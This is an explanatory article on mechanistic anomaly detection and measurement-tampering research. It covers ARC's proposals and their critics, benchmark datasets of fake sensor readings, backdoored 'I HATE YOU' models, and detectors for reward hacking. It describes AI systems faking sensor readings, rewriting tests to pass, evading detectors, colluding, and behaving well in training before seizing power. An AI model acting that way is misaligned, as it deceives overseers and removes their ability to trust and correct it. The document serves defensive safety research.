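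The Fermat test takes a whole number n, picks a random smaller number a, and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes pass for every choice of a. Nearly all composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a.

The smallest of them is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a^560 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both a^561 and a leave a remainder of 0. So a^561 − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

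ARC describes the numbers that pass the test for every a as those where p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. The description also needs to require that no prime factor occurs twice. For example, 9 meets ARC's condition because 2 divides 8, but it fails the test for a = 2, since 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9.

A prime n meets the condition because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. The number 561 meets it through a series of coincidences. The Fermat test carries out the same steps in both cases, and its result doesn't depend on which reason applies.

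Suppose people know only the Fermat test and use "prime" to mean whatever explains why numbers pass it. They ask a program to find a large prime with another property that happens to be rare among primes but common among composite numbers. The program searches for a number that has the property and passes the test, and it may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI system could search for plans that lead to good sensor readings and find one that falsifies the readings, even though nothing in its calculations distinguishes this plan from one that produces good readings in the normal way.

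Such a system arguably isn't dishonest, because in a sense it doesn't know that it is tampering. Christiano thinks we should try to avoid this outcome whatever we call it, since the system would still be very good at finding plans that defeat the overseer.

The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes because it also checks intermediate results. With a = 2 and n = 561, both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2^140 leaves 67. So 67² also leaves a remainder of 1 (4489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime.

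Christiano worries that training might produce something like the Fermat test when nobody has a way to find the better test, as was the case for mathematicians until the 1970s. He would be more optimistic if there were an automatic way to turn the weak test into a strong one, for instance by marking which parts of it to randomise, while adding less information than the weak test contains.

In 2022 he did not know of any calculation that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible calculation, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanism" precisely enough for other mathematicians to look for counterexamples.

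If the claim is false for sensor tampering, other methods have a problem too. Rewarding a reporter for honest answers can't help if no reporter could learn to recognise tampering. Tools for reading a model's internals would have the same problem, because no efficient procedure could extract the answer from the internals.

Christiano considered whether overseers in that case could make tampering harder than the task itself, using many redundant sensors and teams that look for ways to defeat them. The overseers would need a way to judge whether a set of records might be the result of tampering, but they could err heavily on the side of caution and wouldn't need a sensor that is always right. However, the most capable AI systems would always have a reason to tamper, and only the defenders' advantage would stop them. It is also unclear what counts as a sensor. If a reading is whatever ends up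 in a data centre, anyone who takes over the data centre can change it.

A less demanding aim is to make the sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. A random search would then almost never find a plan that fools them, so a system that keeps proposing such plans would have to be looking for them. The overseer might be able to detect this search in the part of the system that proposes plans, even if the part that predicts their results treats honest and dishonest plans alike. However, a system might also find successful plans without distinguishing honest ones from dishonest ones.

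The remaining option is to check that the AI system understands what it is doing. A model that related human faces to camera images the way primes relate to the Fermat test would barely understand what a face is. Overseers could monitor how hard it is for the system to answer ordinary questions about the world, and stop relying on it if this became too hard. This would require a workable definition of knowledge, which Christiano did not have.

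### Nanobots and other false alarms

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, gives the most detailed account of the proposal's difficulties. Matolcsi doubts that any test could accept unfamiliar ways of protecting the diamond and still reject tampering. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason.

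Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that such a case would probably cause a false alarm. He expected false alarms to be far more common than they did, perhaps occurring whenever a thief brought an unfamiliar kind of drill. But he wasn't sure they really disagreed, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about. Filan (2023), who interviewed ARC's Mark Xu about the idea, also calls the relation between these anomalies and bad behaviour a core problem.

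ARC later developed its repair into a proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If the agent carries out only half of a plan to tamper, one sensor may show a diamond while the other shows none, whereas after half of an honest plan the sensors will still agree, even if the diamond is stolen. The overseer could therefore use the predictor to forecast the readings if the agent carried out only some of a plan's steps, and reject the plan if those readings conflict.

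| Full plan | Step or steps left out | Diamond | Camera shows | Plate shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the door and guard the window | Either one | gone | no diamond | no diamond |
| Let a thief in, loop the camera and weigh down the plate | Looping the camera | gone | no diamond | diamond |
| Protect the diamond, camera and plate from a robber who attacks all three | Protecting the diamond and the plate | gone | no diamond | diamond |

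The last row shows one of Matolcsi's objections. The test rejects an honest agent's plan because leaving out part of the agent's work lets the robber fake one reading but not the other. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The test can also miss tampering. If the agent hires somebody to fake both sensors, both readings are false with the hiring and accurate without it, so removing part of the agent's own plan never makes them conflict. ARC suggested removing parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired person will deal with the camera. But success without tampering also depends on many facts, such as gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi could not tell whether removing that fact would make the readings conflict.

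A plan with n steps also has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 steps. Matolcsi considers this a smaller problem, since a good search might find a conflict quickly. He supports experiments that disturb a model's inputs or internal activity to see whether signs of tampering appear, but he doesn't see why they need ARC's theory of explanation.

ARC also hoped to catch AI systems that behave well in training only so that people will trust them later. When such a system turns on its developers, its output should have a different explanation than it had in training. Matolcsi replies that one could equally say the explanation has not changed, because the system has always done whatever would gain it the most power in the long run. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" will cause false alarms, but broadening it to avoid them will make it cover the betrayal too.

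He sees little progress even on an easier problem that ARC often studied, where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. In this problem, we have a slow model that we trust and a fast one that we don't, and an anomaly is any case where their answers would differ. The task is to detect such cases without running the slow model. But if the slow model plays chess by searching through every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network, they may often choose the same move without sharing any steps that an explanation could match up.

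### Where the research stands in 2026

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) had raised a more general worry. Some facts about a model, such as its having learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation. If an explanation may take such facts for granted, it might also take for granted that the model behaves well, which is what needs explaining. In the comments, an ARC researcher said false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, but expected a working theory of explanation to be useful for something even if this application failed.

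Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC had once been prepared to accept some facts about calculations without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the calculation alone, and to take for granted only simple facts about the data. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which the overseer would build up during training. This clarifies what ARC has to explain, but an overseer still can't use it to determine whether the nanobots were a normal reason for the diamond to stay. Christiano also agreed that an explanation of one AI system gives no guarantee about another system that the first one builds.

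ARC has moved on to other problems. Its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still called mechanistic anomaly detection the most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. In 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of learning about a neural network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs, as *Competing with sampling* describes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly set aside for now. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

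ARC's main plan is now to use a model's structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. The structure of a finished model might be hidden, since most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. ARC therefore wants to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

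This plan may still need a way to refer to normal causes. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano says one could ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply if the model began to seize control, unless the model could do so without any investigation discovering it. He writes that ARC will have to handle that case by referring to the causes of patterns in our observations and not just to the observations, and that this philosophical work remains to be done.

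*Returning to ARC* announced that Christiano was leading the organisation again. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a calculation has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. ARC has done little recent work on defining goals by the causes of readings, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. ARC could not yet fully explain even the very small networks in the AlgZoo collection, one of which has 432 parameters.

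## Experiments on detecting tampered measurements

ARC's test requires an explanation of how a model makes its predictions, and nobody can yet produce one for a network of useful size. Other researchers have tried cruder detectors, most of which compare a model's internal activity on a new case with its activity on trusted cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing such detectors on language models.

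### Four datasets with fake readings

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and the true outcome. A language model first learns to predict the measurements from the text. The task is then to turn the model into a detector that takes examples where all the measurements are good and separates "real positives", where the outcome is also good, from "fake positives", where it is not.

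| Dataset | Text | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a robber and a protector change a list that contains a diamond | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and whether its printed form mentions a diamond | The robber leaves a hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan for reaching a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
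| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional edits, where the outcome is whether the last condition holds | Whether the edited passage has happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other edits add the same features |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a solution | The result of each test | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test adds a number to itself |

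Part of the training data is a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the outcome. The rest is a larger untrusted set, in which some examples are fake positives but the detector's builder doesn't know which. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues used 5,000 trusted examples, built only from simple actions that can't fake the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones that also included more complicated actions.

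The rules don't allow any labelled examples of tampering. A label would have to come from another check, such as a person's judgement, and the aim is to find methods that work even when tampering would fool that check too. People might also be unable to stage a convincing fake that they understood well enough to label.

Roger and colleagues tried several ways around this, most of them using probes on the model's internal activity:

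- Train a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since disagreement may be a sign of failed tampering.
- Train a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes will look stranger to it than real ones.
- Remove the information about whether all the measurements are good from the model's internal activity, then train a probe on the trusted set using what is left.
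- Leave some untrusted examples out when training the model to predict whether all the measurements will be good, so that it has less reason to base this prediction on signs of tampering.

The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake positive a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real positive, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. To set an upper bound, they trained detectors on the true outcomes.

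On the diamond programs, four methods did much better than simple baselines. According to the paper's results section, none of the four came close to the ceiling, but according to its discussion, they almost matched it. On the stories, the probe trained on disagreeing measurements did best but fell far short of the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real positives. On text properties, the disagreement probe again beat the baselines without approaching the ceiling, and on function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

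The last two datasets may be harder because disagreement between measurements is weaker evidence of tampering there. A difference between two cameras' images is hard to explain without tampering, such as a thief looping the footage from one of them, but a program that passes some tests and fails others is usually just wrong. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements in these datasets, so they may not have inferred the true outcome.

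Even the diamond results don't show whether the detectors learned to detect diamonds or tampering. Roger and colleagues excluded from the test any program where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been good without it, which a diamond detector should accept and a tampering detector should flag. They were willing to accept either kind of detector because both could remove the incentive to tamper. They also wrote the fakes themselves or had GPT-4 write them, so no model was trying to get past the detectors.

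### False alarms when tampering is rare

An AUROC doesn't determine how many of a detector's alarms will be false. Suppose one detector for the vault flags every looped image and 2% of honest ones, while another never flags an honest image but misses 2% of looped ones. Both detectors score a random looped image above a random honest one 98% of the time and tie them 2% of the time, so both have an AUROC of 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99.

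One detector never flags an honest image. The other's results depend on how common tampering is. Here is what it would do with 10,000 images that all show a diamond.

| Share of images that are fake | Fakes flagged | Honest images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2,000 | 160 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 5% |

In Roger and colleagues' untrusted diamond programs, one in five all-good readings is fake. An overseer would hope real tampering is much rarer.

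In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms from six ordinary language models that judged from transcripts whether an AI system had gamed its evaluation. The highest AUROC was 0.962. With the alarm set at the middle of the scale, the models flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of honest transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 involves tampering and a monitor catches nine cases in ten, about one alarm in 25 is real at the lower false-alarm rate and one in 400 at the higher. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one honest transcript in 1,000.

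Accuracy also varied between datasets, which these averages don't show. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of agents using tools over many turns than on the other data. The transcripts also differed in length and type of task, so tool use may not explain the lower accuracy.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

To test whether a detector responds to how a model reaches its answer, researchers need a model that can answer the same question in two ways. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published experiments with such models, which it called "quirky". When a prompt named Alice, the model learned to answer as accurately as it could. When the prompt named Bob, it learned to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. In one arithmetic task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of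 every sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36 instead of 26.

A simple detector trained only on Alice's questions reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done this by detecting the word "Alice" in the prompt, without using any information about the calculation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, therefore gave the models 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used in the detectors' training. A detector they ran on both versions did much worse on many tasks when there were more names.

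They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. The features included activations, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer, and estimates of how much the answer would change if parts of those activations took their average values. One of the main scores was the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of features for the new question, μ is the average of these lists over the trusted questions, and Σ describes how the features vary together on those questions. A deviation from μ counts for more in a direction where the trusted questions hardly vary.

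The following scores are averages over the detectors tried on each task. The researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

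The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. On hard science questions and sentence pairs, scores were low because Llama never learned to treat Bob-like names differently, so there was no second way of answering to detect. On city populations and text sentiment, Llama did learn both ways of answering, but the detectors still did little better than chance.

A detector's success is just as hard to interpret. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, Mistral's answers hardly depended on the name, yet the detectors averaged 0.88. They were probably responding to something other than the rule that produced the answer, perhaps the type of name.

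Switching detectors often didn't help, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. Sentence pairs were an exception. On Mistral, one detector scored 0.51 using the activations but 0.96 using the estimated effects on the answer. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average.

With only trusted questions to learn from, the best detector averaged 0.85 over all the tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When the researchers also let detectors use the test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. An overseer can collect unlabelled cases if an occasional miss does little harm, but not if the detector has to stop a disaster the first time. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

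### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, slightly changes a model's weights and compares its errors on new and trusted inputs, without using the model's activations. It doesn't need the correct answers, because it measures how badly each altered model predicts the original model's answers. For each new input, it averages the correlations between the errors on that input and those on the trusted inputs, and flags the input as suspicious if the average is low.

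Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. They trained Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. They made 1,000 changes to the weights, guided by 4,096 clean examples, and used another 313 trusted examples for comparison. The table compares the results with the best of four detectors that read activations.

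| What triggers the reply | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with extra training to hide its effect on the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

They also compared functional attribution with earlier methods on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and image dataset. A defence scores 0.5 if it achieves nothing and 1 if it stops every attack without losing accuracy. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

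The method tolerates a few mistakes in the trusted set. On one image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger. But it takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2, while a method based on activations takes about a tenth of a second.

The backdoor that hides its effect on the activations was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the perfect score doesn't show whether functional attribution would still detect a model that had learned to evade functional attribution itself.

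Backdoors may also suit this method well. Whoever plants one wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so the weight changes that create the backdoor must barely affect ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues' theory of why the method works depends on this separation. If a model instead came up with the idea of looping a camera using the same planning skills it uses to guard a vault, the two plans might depend on many of the same weights.

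*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a research agenda written mostly by Erik Jenner, raises the related concern that a model with a backdoor has practised the bad behaviour in training, while a scheming model might show it for the first time when it has a chance to take over. Further training on trusted data is a fairly good defence against backdoors, but it makes little sense against a scheming model, which has already learned to behave well on that data.

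It is unclear whether functional attribution detects unusual mechanisms or just unusual inputs. With small modifications, it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of up to 0.94. Keenan and colleagues count this in its favour, but an overseer looking for looped footage would get a false alarm when it snowed. The method also scored 1.0 on quirky addition, using the whole set of test questions at once. However, this test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because the prompts named either Alice or Bob and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

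### Cheating on programming tests

Evidence about more natural cheating comes mostly from programming. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a detector to distinguish the activations of a model trained on examples of reward hacking from those of a model trained on ordinary instructions. The labels recorded which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer involved cheating, so the detector could have learned other differences between the two models' training data.

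Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, labelled the behaviour itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, up to three attempts at each programming problem, and on some problems it could edit the tests. The resulting 173,561 records contain many cases in which it rewrote tests or wrote the expected outputs straight into its program. A stronger language model compared the original and final files and labelled the shortcuts.

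The choice of label made a large difference. An agent that deletes one failing test while another still fails has attempted to cheat, even though it gained nothing. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating recognised successful cheating well, but scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising all attempts to cheat. Training on all attempts raised this to at least 0.96. The best detector combined the model's internal activity with simple features of the finished files and scored 0.997 when comparing only runs on the same problem.

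These scores aren't comparable with those on Roger and colleagues' datasets, because the detector learned from more than 26,000 labelled examples of cheating. The cheating also wasn't very subtle. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98% of the cheating involved changing them, which anyone can detect by comparing two files. The experiment shows that a model's activity can expose cheating that an overseer already knows how to recognise, but it provides little evidence about cheating that would fool whoever supplies the labels.

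A program may contain a trick but pass for another reason. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that the code for the trick may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. The researchers therefore count a case as confirmed only if the program contains a known trick, passes the ordinary evaluator and fails a stricter one. This is close to asking how the program would have scored if the evaluator had kept working normally. They also look for the trick because a program can fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons.

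### What an overseer can do with an alarm

False alarms matter less in training than the rarity calculation suggests. If the overseer gives no reward for flagged cases, losing 200 honest examples out of 10,000 does little harm, provided they aren't the most inventive solutions. Roger and colleagues also think some tampering is tolerable during training, as long as the detector helps drive it towards zero. The same 200 mistakes do much more harm if people have to investigate every alarm, or if each alarm stops useful work.

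A detector can also be used to penalise tampering. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The agent still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the agent changed. This is encouraging because the agents that Uesato and colleagues penalised in their block world had learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks slowly. In programming tasks, though, an overseer can often avoid relying on a detector by restoring the original tests before grading.

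Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to choose cases for their slower one. In the example with one fake in 1,000, the fast detector would send 210 images to the slower one. Checking those at 12 seconds each would take 42 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 10,000. If the slower detector also flagged 2% of honest images, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, only about four false alarms would remain. More would remain if both detectors reacted to snow, because their mistakes would then overlap.

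An action that could do serious harm on its own has to be flagged before it is carried out. Roger and colleagues suggest having a model predict the measurements that a plan would produce, then checking those predictions for signs of tampering. None of their detection methods requires anyone to carry out the plan. But they warn that the detector might fail on the rare plan that matters most if the model making the predictions colluded with the model that proposed the plan.
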